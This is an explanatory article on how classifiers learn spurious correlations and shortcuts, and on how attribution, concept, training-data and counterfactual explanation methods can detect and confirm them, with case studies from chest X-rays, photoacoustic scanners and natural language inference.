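# Using explanation methods to find spurious correlations and reduce the data a model needs

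## Spurious correlations and the methods that explain predictions

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or X-ray scans, into classes. It learns from training data, which consists of examples that people have already labelled with the right class. The labels don't include the reasons for them, so if some incidental property of the input goes along with a label often enough, a model can score well by relying on that property and learn little of the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan. Since pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could make a reasonable guess from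 the hospital alone.

Lung tissue is the *core feature* of that task, the feature that should decide the answer. The link between the token and the diagnosis is a *spurious correlation*, a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. The token became a *shortcut* because a trained model relied on it. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model never uses as shortcuts.

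The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a formal definition. Some subset $F_{\text{relevant}}$ of the input features $F_{\text{input}}$ solves the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside $F_{\text{relevant}}$ is spurious, even if it is perfect. Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing on water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Which features are relevant depends on the task. For someone sorting birds by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird's shape is the spurious one.

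Statisticians use "spurious" differently, to describe a correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that such a correlation can still be stable and useful. The tides correlate with the brightness of the night because both depend on the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, but the tide still predicts it fairly well. Whether a model may use a cue like that is a decision about the task that more data cannot settle.

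Researchers often name this phenomenon after Clever Hans, a horse that its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports 102 tests with large blinders. When the horse could see the questioner (56 tests), 89% of the answers were right. When it could not (35 tests), 6% were. Questioners unknowingly jerked their heads slightly upward when the taps reached the right number, and the horse responded to that cue. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movement on purpose, which let him control the horse's answers. Hiding a cue incompletely can make a shortcut look like competence. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had misled several observers in this way, because the horse could sometimes see around them. In the 39 tests where nobody could be sure what it had seen, 72% of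 the answers were right.

### A thousand images and one watermark

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, half of class A and half of class B, and a watermark appears on most of the B images and few of the A images. A *group* is the set of examples that have the same label and either all contain the cue (here, the watermark) or all lack it, so this dataset has four groups. Suppose also that a model uses only the watermark and predicts B whenever the watermark is present.

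| Group | Images | Model's answer | Accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no watermark | 490 | A | 100% |
| A, watermark | 10 | B | 0% |
| B, watermark | 490 | B | 100% |
| B, no watermark | 10 | A | 0% |

The model gets 980 of the 1,000 images right, and it will again score about 98% on new images from the same source. On a test set where the four groups are equal in size, it scores 50%, which is no better than chance. Its *average accuracy*, the mean of the four group accuracies, is also 50%, and its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest of the four, is 0%.

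A model that uses the core feature imperfectly, and is right 95% of the time in every group, has an ordinary test accuracy of 95%. A developer who chooses between the two models by test accuracy will pick the one that relies on the watermark.

Real networks come close to this caricature. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built several datasets with exactly these proportions, 1,000 images each, and trained an 18-layer image network on them from scratch. In one, the task was to tell smiling from unsmiling faces, and the cue was the opacity of a watermark in the corner. The network scored 94.0% on the validation set, which had the same skew as the training set. Developers use these held-out images to choose between models. The network scored 51.3% on a balanced test set and 7.3% in the worst group. A subtler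 cue did less harm. With blond hair as the label and gender as the cue, average accuracy was 72.7% and worst-group accuracy was 38.2%. The validation set was little help even to someone who knew about the groups, because only two of its 200 images came from each rare group, and accuracy on two images can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

The shortfall also appears in larger datasets. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, made by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on ordinary test data but 60.0% in its worst group.

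Ordinary test accuracy cannot reveal the problem, because the test images carry the same correlation as the training images. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore classify the pictures perfectly by shape, number of white pixels or location, and testing it on similar pictures could not show which rule it had learned. Moving the objects showed that a simple network had learned location. Measuring accuracy separately on images with and without a watermark exposes a model that relies on the watermark just as quickly, but only someone who already suspects the watermark can group the images this way. Explanation methods, which are procedures that report what a model's prediction depends on,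 may raise that suspicion, but their record is mixed when nobody had thought of the cue beforehand.

### Why training favours easy cues

Standard training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average error on the training set. In the example, guessing would get about 500 of the 1,000 images wrong. Learning the watermark cuts that to 20, and a large network can memorise those 20 exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that increasing a network's size can make the problem worse for this reason. They gave the rare groups extra weight when training on celebrity photographs, but worst-group error still rose from 25.6% in their smallest network to over 60% in networks large enough to fit every training image. They attribute this to training favouring solutions that need less memorising.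 If the core feature is noisy and the cue is clean, relying on the cue leaves fewer exceptions to memorise.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves, for a small case, that a network can learn a spurious feature at the expense of the correct rule. The paper studies a two-layer network whose inputs are lists of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $-x_1x_2$, so it is $+1$ when the first two values differ. Neither value predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third value, $x_3$, equals the label in a share $1-\lambda$ of the examples. Under stochastic gradient descent, which trains the network in small steps on batches of data, the weight on $x_3$ grows exponentially from early on. The feature that combines $x_1$ and $x_2$ grows too, but with a head start smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$.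 Once the network confidently classifies the majority of examples, where $x_3$ equals the label, they contribute little to further training, and the large weight on $x_3$ suppresses the combined feature. As $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where $x_3$ equals the label and to 0 on the rest, even with enough data for the network to have learned the correct rule had $x_3$ been absent.

The theorem assumes that the share of counterexamples, $\lambda$, shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. In simulations with larger fixed shares, the network eventually learned the core feature but kept the spurious one in separate neurons. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already found in experiments that the spurious feature persists. The network therefore learns easy cues first, but whether it also learns the core feature depends on how many counterexamples there are.

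### Scoring the parts of an input

*Feature attribution* scores each part of a single input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to a trained model's output. For images, the scores laid over the picture make a *heatmap*. We write $F(x)$ for the model's score for one class, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the parts of the input $x$.

The simplest score is the gradient, $\partial F/\partial x_i$: how fast the output changes as part $i$ changes slightly. It fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a neutral baseline $x'$, for instance a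 black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable case with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the entire change in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property that the paper calls completeness.

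Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces one part of the input with a neutral value, a grey patch for example, and records the change, $F(x)-F(x_{\text{without }i})$. The trouble comes when parts work together, since removing any one of them may undo the whole effect. Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share a joint cost, deal with this by starting from the baseline, switching the parts on one at a time, and averaging each part's contribution over all possible orders:

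$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[F\big(x_{\text{before }i\text{ in }\pi}\,\cup\, i\big)-F\big(x_{\text{before }i\text{ in }\pi}\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over every order $\pi$, and parts not yet switched on keep their baseline values. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 factorial orders, so in practice people sample only a few. Each sampled order takes 10,000 runs of the model, while Sundararajan and colleagues give a figure of 20 to 300 for integrated gradients.

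These methods can disagree when nothing has gone wrong with any of them. Take $F=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with the input $(1,3)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$, a case that the same paper uses to compare integrated gradients with Shapley values:

| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |

Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two positive inputs, and the output is 1. Measured against a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, Shapley values split it equally between the two, and occlusion gives each input full credit. Each method measures something slightly different about the model, so a heatmap means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

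Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network. It starts with the output as the total "relevance" and hands it down layer by layer to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation property: the relevance in every layer must add up to the same total,

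$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_{k}R_k^{(l+1)}=\sum_{i}R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

A common rule gives each neuron $i$ a share of neuron $k$'s relevance in proportion to what it fed into $k$, which is its activation $a_i$ times the connection weight $w_{ik}$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

If a neuron with relevance 2 received inputs of 3 and −1, those inputs get relevance 3 and −1. A negative score marks evidence against the class. Bach and colleagues show that a decomposition can satisfy conservation and still be meaningless. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can receive different relevance scores, because the rule depends on each network's internal structure.

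On the smiling-face network, the method did show the shortcut. In the heatmaps that Delzer and Bender print, a bold watermark counts strongly towards "smiling", sometimes so strongly that the mouth hardly matters. But a heatmap can only highlight what is in the image. In the thousand-image example, half of the images are unmarked. Occlusion gives a blank map for these because no grey patch changes the watermark reader's output, even though the absence of a watermark decided the answer. Looking at a few heatmaps is therefore a weak test, which is one reason for clustering the heatmaps of a whole dataset.

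### Concepts, training examples and altered inputs

People tend to think in terms of watermarks, stripes or snow rather than pixels. A *concept activation vector* is a direction in a network's internal activations, the numbers that its intermediate layers compute, that stands for a concept people can name. The method needs a trained network, a choice of layer, some examples that contain the concept and some that do not. As *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) lays out the steps, one records the activations of both sets at layer $\ell$ and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the dividing plane. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) then measures how the score for class $k$ responds to a small step in that direction:

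$$S_k(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{h_k\big(f_\ell(x)+\epsilon v\big)-h_k\big(f_\ell(x)\big)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $f_\ell(x)$ stands for the layer's activations and $h_k$ for the rest of the network. The method outputs the share of inputs of class $k$ for which $S_k$ is positive. Users repeat the procedure with several random comparison sets and apply a significance test to rule out results that an arbitrary direction would also give.

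The direction itself can be wrong. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that vectors taken from linear classifiers can yield arbitrary scores, because noise in the activations also affects the classifier's weights. In a test on synthetic birds, where the right answer was known, noise made wings appear to be evidence against a class in one network when they were evidence for it. The paper proposes computing the vector from the covariance between the activations and the concept's presence instead. The choice of examples also matters. Delzer and Bender take them all from a single class, because otherwise the direction mixes the watermark with other differences between classes A and B. In the thousand-image example, that leaves ten watermarked images of class A. The method is better suited to checking for a suspected correlation than to finding new ones, because someone has to name the concept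 beforehand.

*Training-data attribution* looks for the source of a prediction in the training set. It takes the model, its training examples and one prediction, and gives each training example a score for its influence on that prediction. The direct way to measure this is to delete an example, retrain, and see what changes, which is far too slow to do for every example. Influence functions estimate the effect from the trained model alone. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z_{\text{test}}$,

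$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where $L$ is the loss (the measure of error that training lowers), $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The result is the rate at which the test loss would change if $z$ counted for slightly more in training. A positive score means that $z$ makes the error on the test example worse. Suppose the watermark reader assigns a watermarked image of class A to B. One would expect watermarked B images among the most harmful training examples and the ten watermarked A images among the most helpful, and a person who looked through both lists might notice what they share. The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss. For a large network $H$ is also too big to invert, so practical versions approximate it.

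A *counterfactual example* is an input changed as little as possible so that the model's answer changes. The method takes a model, an input $x$ and a target class $t$, and returns an altered input:

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{\tilde x}\; d(x,\tilde x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat y(\tilde x)=t,\;\; \tilde x\in\mathcal M$$

Here $d$ measures the size of the change, $\hat y$ is the model's answer, and $\mathcal M$ is the set of realistic inputs. The last condition keeps the changed input realistic, so that a person can see what changed. Without it, the smallest change that flips an image classifier is usually a faint pattern of noise, from which a person can learn nothing about the features the model uses. When Delzer and Bender used a generator to produce smiling versions of unsmiling faces, it sometimes altered the mouth and sometimes left the mouth alone and made the watermark bolder. An altered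 watermark with an unaltered mouth is a fairly direct sign of a shortcut, since the person in the picture is still not smiling. The method requires a second model that can generate realistic images, and that model makes errors of its own.

### Data efficiency

*Data efficiency* is how much performance a model gains per example collected or labelled. Spurious correlations lower it because the cue already predicts the label of most new examples. If someone doubles the thousand-image dataset from the same source, 980 of the new images agree with the watermark and about 20 contradict it, so finding each counterexample takes about fifty labels. A model that relies only on the watermark still scores 98%. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when datasets grow by orders of magnitude. A dataset's composition can matter more than its size. In their experiments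 on model size, Sagawa and colleagues removed examples from the majority groups, leaving under 5% of the data. A large network trained on this subset did about as well, both on average and in the worst group, as a small network trained on all the data.

Explanations might raise data efficiency in three ways. The first is to guide data collection. A team that knows about the watermark can search for watermarked images of class A instead of collecting a hundred images to find one. The second is to add information to each label. The label "class B" does not identify which part of the image makes it class B. If an annotator also outlines the object, that same image rules out the watermark, though outlining takes more time per image. The third is to correct a model that has already learned the shortcut, using an explanation to locate the cue inside the network or to create the missing cases. Ten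 real counterexamples might then be as effective as several hundred.

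## Reading single explanations and confirming what they suggest

An explanation of a single prediction can suggest that a model relies on a shortcut, but it isn't enough to establish this. A heatmap that highlights a watermark shows only that one attribution method gave the watermark a high score on one image. The score may be a quirk of the method, and the model may not rely on the watermark in other images. To confirm the shortcut, a developer has to change the cue and see whether the model's answers change. Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans in a similar way, by moving his head on purpose to see whether the horse would respond.

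### From suspicion to test

The procedure has six steps. For the thousand images with the watermark, they are:

1. Explain a sample of the model's predictions, both correct and wrong ones.
2. Name a suspected cue precisely enough that someone else could find it in a new image, such as "a watermark in the lower right corner".
3. Explain more images that contain the watermark, and compute the explanation for class B, the class that the watermark goes with.
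4. Paste the watermark onto images that lack it, or erase it from images that have it, and record how the model's answers change.
5. Make a control edit of the same size that has nothing to do with the cue, such as pasting a random patch of another image into the same corner.
6. Test the model on images from another source, where watermark and class are unlikely to go together in the same way.

The sample needs to include correct predictions because a shortcut like the watermark leads mostly to correct predictions, and because mistakes may not reveal it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) cites an earlier study whose participants looked through many of a text classifier's mistakes without noticing serious flaws in its training data.

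*Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) recommends explaining inputs that contain the cue, for the class the cue is associated with. A heatmap of an image without a watermark cannot highlight one, and a heatmap for another class may show the watermark only as evidence against that class. The study also found that attribution methods sometimes highlight a cue that the model ignores. Distinguishing such a *false alarm* from a real finding requires editing the cue and checking whether the model's output changes.

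### The spurious score

Adding a cue to many inputs yields a number. Adebayo and colleagues define a model's *spurious score* for a cue $c$ and the class $j$ that the cue goes with as

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}=P\big(\hat y(x+c)=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\big)$$

where $x$ is an input without the cue, $x+c$ is the same input with the cue added, and $\hat y$ is the model's answer. Among the inputs that the model does not already assign to class $j$, the score is the share that switch to $j$ when someone adds the cue.

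Suppose a tester has 200 unmarked images, and the model assigns 160 of them to A and 40 to B. The tester excludes the 40, since they cannot switch to B, and pastes the watermark onto the other 160. The model now assigns 144 of these to B, so the spurious score is 144/160 = 0.90. As a control, the tester pastes a plain grey rectangle of the same size in the same place, and only 8 of the 160 images switch, a score of 0.05. The watermark itself must therefore account for most of the effect. If the rectangle had switched 130 images, the tester would have learned that the model reacts to almost anything in that corner.

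Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for a cue, and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested. They chose these thresholds to get two clearly different sets of models for an experiment. A developer's model may well score in between, and a score of 0.4 is still a serious fault because it means the cue flips two answers in five. The score also counts only changed answers. A watermark that raises the probability of class B from 5% to 45% on every image leaves the score at zero, so many studies measure the change in the model's probability instead.

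### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known example of a shortcut found by reading explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues planted the shortcut to see whether people would notice it. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course looked at ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. Then they saw the same ten images with explanations and answered again.

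The explanations came from LIME, an attribution method that the paper introduced. LIME hides random combinations of image regions, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. The regions with the largest weights form the explanation. In the photo of a husky that the classifier took for a wolf, those regions were snow. After students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

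That is a large change, but the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations, and being asked the same questions again can lead people to change their answers. The ten images also included both mistakes that pointed to the snow, which is presumably why 12 students suspected it from the start. In a later study with 200 people, explanations did not help participants who had not been warned about the cue.

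The students' answers are evidence about people rather than the classifier. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. It used features from an early layer of an image network and may have responded to brightness low in the frame, which people called "snow". Pasting a pale floor under a husky would show whether the classifier was responding to snow or to brightness. A developer who skipped that test might collect photographs of huskies in snow and still have a model that fails on huskies on a beach.

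The same paper contains a more realistic case, with a test on data from another source. The researchers trained two classifiers to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. They trained one on the original messages, which contain giveaways such as author names and header lines, and the other on copies from which they had deleted many of these giveaways by hand.

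| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on web pages from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone relying on the ordinary test would choose the worse classifier. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning compared explanations from the two classifiers, seeing at most six messages and six words per message, and most of them picked the better one. Explanations made of words are easy to judge because anyone can see that an author's name is irrelevant to the content of a message. It takes a radiologist to judge whether a bright patch near the diaphragm matters.

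### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models from the same kind of data. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from a collection of 112,120 taken at a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly.

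The researchers first tested the models on X-rays from another source, the region of Valencia in Spain. The models did well on new images from the two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Models trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from their own source and badly on the other dataset. This surprised the researchers, who had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data because the positives and negatives came from the same region. However, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, in different years.

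An earlier study of pneumonia shows how well a model could score using only a cue of this sort. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking patients in the first two systems only by how common pneumonia was in each system gave 0.861.

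A model's performance can drop at new hospitals even if it doesn't use a shortcut, and DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop. The first was that large networks might be especially prone to it, but a smaller network and a logistic regression showed the same drop. The second was that the task itself might differ, since images chosen for publication probably show clearer signs of disease than images labelled by a laboratory test. But the drop did not disappear when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

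The next step was to make heatmaps with a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images, here X-rays without COVID-19, instead of using a single black one. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the collections.

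The researchers also trained a pair of image generators to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and back. The generators changed how opaque the lungs looked, as real disease would, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. Such generators learn what distinguishes the two collections, whether or not a classifier uses it. The classifiers reliably gave the opposite answer on the altered images, so the altered features included most of what they relied on. However, this test could not show how much they relied on the lungs and how much on the markers.

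To test the effect of the markers alone, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the negative image, the model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. In the positive image, the log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Only four patches in the negative image had a larger effect than the marker, and none in the positive image did. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive X-rays, raised the log odds by 6.57, again far more than most random patches did.

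These edits prove that a marker or the position of the shoulders can change the model's output on the images tested, but they do not measure how much of the model's accuracy depends on either. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of it came from real signs of disease, but they inferred this share rather than measuring it. Half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the remaining half may depend on cues present at both the original and new hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, and the positioning of patients differed between positives and negatives in both datasets. If men test positive more often than women everywhere, a model that detects sex will pass an external test without detecting COVID-19. According to the Allen School (2021), the researchers' own department, DeGrave thought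 it unlikely that hospitals were using the models widely.

### Two scanners of the same model

Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease from such scans of the calf. Each of their 295 subjects had been scanned on one of two machines of the same make and model. Each machine leaves traces in its images, such as streaks from broken sensors or rings of electronic noise.

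The researchers built training sets of 96 scans that differed in the correlation $\varphi$ between machine and diagnosis. At $\varphi=-1$, machine 1 supplied all the scans of healthy subjects and machine 2 all the scans of patients. At $\varphi=-0.5$, machine 1 supplied 36 of the 48 scans of healthy subjects and 12 of the 48 scans of patients. At $\varphi=0$, each machine supplied half of the scans in each group.

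The researchers used a version of Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap by weighting the activations of a network layer by their gradients, and averaged the heatmaps over a balanced test set. With $\varphi=0$, the heatmaps highlighted the middle of the image, where one would expect the disease to show in the tissue. As the correlation grew stronger, the highlighted areas moved towards noisy regions deep in the tissue and then above the skin, where there is no tissue. At $\varphi=-1$, the heatmaps followed an arc that matches the known noise pattern.

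Heatmaps like these make a shortcut likely. The proof came from testing each network on data with other correlations between machine and diagnosis. The supplement by Bender and colleagues gives the resulting AUCs:

| Correlation in training | Test at −1 | Test at −0.5 | Test at 0 | Test at 0.5 | Test at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
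| −1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The network trained on balanced data does about equally well whatever the bias in the test data. The one trained at −0.5 does better than that when the test data share its bias, but hardly better than guessing when they have an equally strong opposite bias, and worse than guessing when the opposite bias is complete.

This design does not require editing images, so it avoids the artefacts that editing can introduce. But it requires knowing which machine took each scan, and having enough scans of every combination to assemble the test sets. It also does not show which trace of the machine the network uses, though the heatmaps point to the noise pattern as one candidate. The researchers had set the correlation themselves, so the heatmaps did not discover the problem. The two machines were different versions, and machines of the same version might differ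 less.

### UNMASK: proposing and checking cues in text

For text, a computer can carry out most of the procedure. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system in which a language model, instead of a person, reads the explanations and proposes cues. The system then checks each cue with edited texts. Its main test is on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had found that in MNLI, the usual training set, words like "never" correlate with contradiction, and words shared by the premise and hypothesis correlate with entailment, so the system had known cues to rediscover.

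In the first stage, the language model GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests recurring surface patterns as possible cues. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, one line checks whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list that includes "no", "never" and "didn't". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if not. On MNLI this produced 625 patterns, and 172 remained after repairs and the removal of duplicates.

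The system then runs each line of code on 5,000 training examples. It keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part. The ten highest-scoring patterns go on to the next stage. These are spurious correlations in the dataset, and nobody has looked at a trained model yet.

Next comes a screening test of the model itself. It uses the texts where the cue is present but the correct label is a different one from the label that the cue goes with, such as hypotheses that contain "never" but do not contradict the premise. A model that relies on "never" will still answer "contradiction" for many of these. The test compares the rate of that answer, $r_{\text{present}}$, with the rate $r_{\text{absent}}$ in control texts without the cue:

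$$z=\frac{r_{\text{present}}-r_{\text{absent}}}{\sqrt{\bar r(1-\bar r)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{present}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{absent}}}\right)}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the rate across both sets of texts combined. Suppose the model answers "contradiction" for 30% of 200 texts with the cue and for 10% of 1,000 controls. That makes 60 + 100 = 160 such answers in 1,200 texts, so $\bar r\approx0.133$. The square root is about 0.0263, so $z=0.20/0.0263\approx7.6$. The system requires a p-value below 0.01, which corresponds to a $z$ above about 2.3, so this cue passes easily.

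A high $z$ still does not show that the word caused the answer. Sentences with "never" may also be shorter, or concern other subjects, and the model might respond to those differences. The last stage therefore edits the texts. GPT-4o rewrites a text with as few changes as possible so that the cue disappears and the correct label stays the same. The line of code verifies that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still holds. A rejected rewrite goes back with comments for another attempt. For each accepted pair, the system records the change in the model's probability for the label $y_k$ that the cue goes with:

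$$\Delta p=p(y_k\mid x_{\text{edited}})-p(y_k\mid x)$$

It counts a cue as confirmed if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and is statistically significant at the 0.01 level.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training each three times on MNLI. All ten cues passed the screening test on both. The edits confirmed nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three runs. Five of the ten were:

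| Cue | Goes with | Odds ratio in the data | Average change on BERT | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "All"-type word in one sentence, "no"-type word in the other | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 points | BERT only |
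| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 points | Neither |

The odds ratio measures how many times higher the odds of the label are when the cue is present. It was a poor guide to which cues the models used, because the cue with the highest ratio was the only one that failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this to mean that neither model relies on that cue, but the evidence is weak. The average drop on BERT was 7.4 points, well over the 3 points required and close to the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed. But the negation result comes from 421 edited texts and this one from 27, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. The cue is therefore better described as "not confirmed" than "not used". The four cues that passed screening but failed editing on RoBERTa are more informative, because three of them had an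 average effect under 3 points. Anyone who relied on screening alone would have concluded that RoBERTa uses those three.

The system should not confirm cues as spurious when they are part of the task. In a check on two sets of film reviews, it proposed words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which had odds ratios of about 5 on average. Thirteen of these cues occurred in enough texts to test on BERT, and the edits confirmed none. An edit that keeps a review negative has to replace "terrible" with another criticism, which BERT evidently handled just as well.

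The results on detecting toxic online comments are harder to interpret, because the system can establish that a model depends on a cue, but a person still has to decide whether it should. The edits confirmed all ten cues on both models. Six were mentions of groups such as Muslims or black people, and a model that treats such a mention as a sign of toxicity has clearly learned a shortcut. But the largest effect, a drop of 67 points on BERT, came from words like "idiot" and "stupid". Most people would call these a core feature, since insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic.

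The lines of code can also sort the training data into groups without anyone labelling it. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only the last layer of BERT on balanced groups of comments. When comments were grouped by toxicity and the people mentioned, accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand. The same method achieved little on natural language inference. A different method, which trains the model alongside a second model that is given only the cues, raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set where the words shared by two sentences are misleading. One run of the search and the editing costs under ten dollars in language model fees.

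### How confirmation fails

A model may react to artifacts of the editing itself. A pasted patch has hard edges, for example, and a network that never saw such edges in training may react to them whatever the patch contains. The random patches in the COVID-19 study control for this because they have edges too. UNMASK has no such control. It compares each text only with its edited version, never with a rewrite that keeps the cue, so GPT-4o's style alone could change the answers. Style probably doesn't explain most of the results, though, because for three of the cues, the same rewritten texts that changed BERT's answers left RoBERTa's almost unchanged.

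An edit can also remove part of the core feature. A reviewer checked 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label, but the rate was lower for inference texts, at 45 of 50. Typical failures softened the meaning, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". A model that becomes less confident of a contradiction after such an edit is responding correctly.

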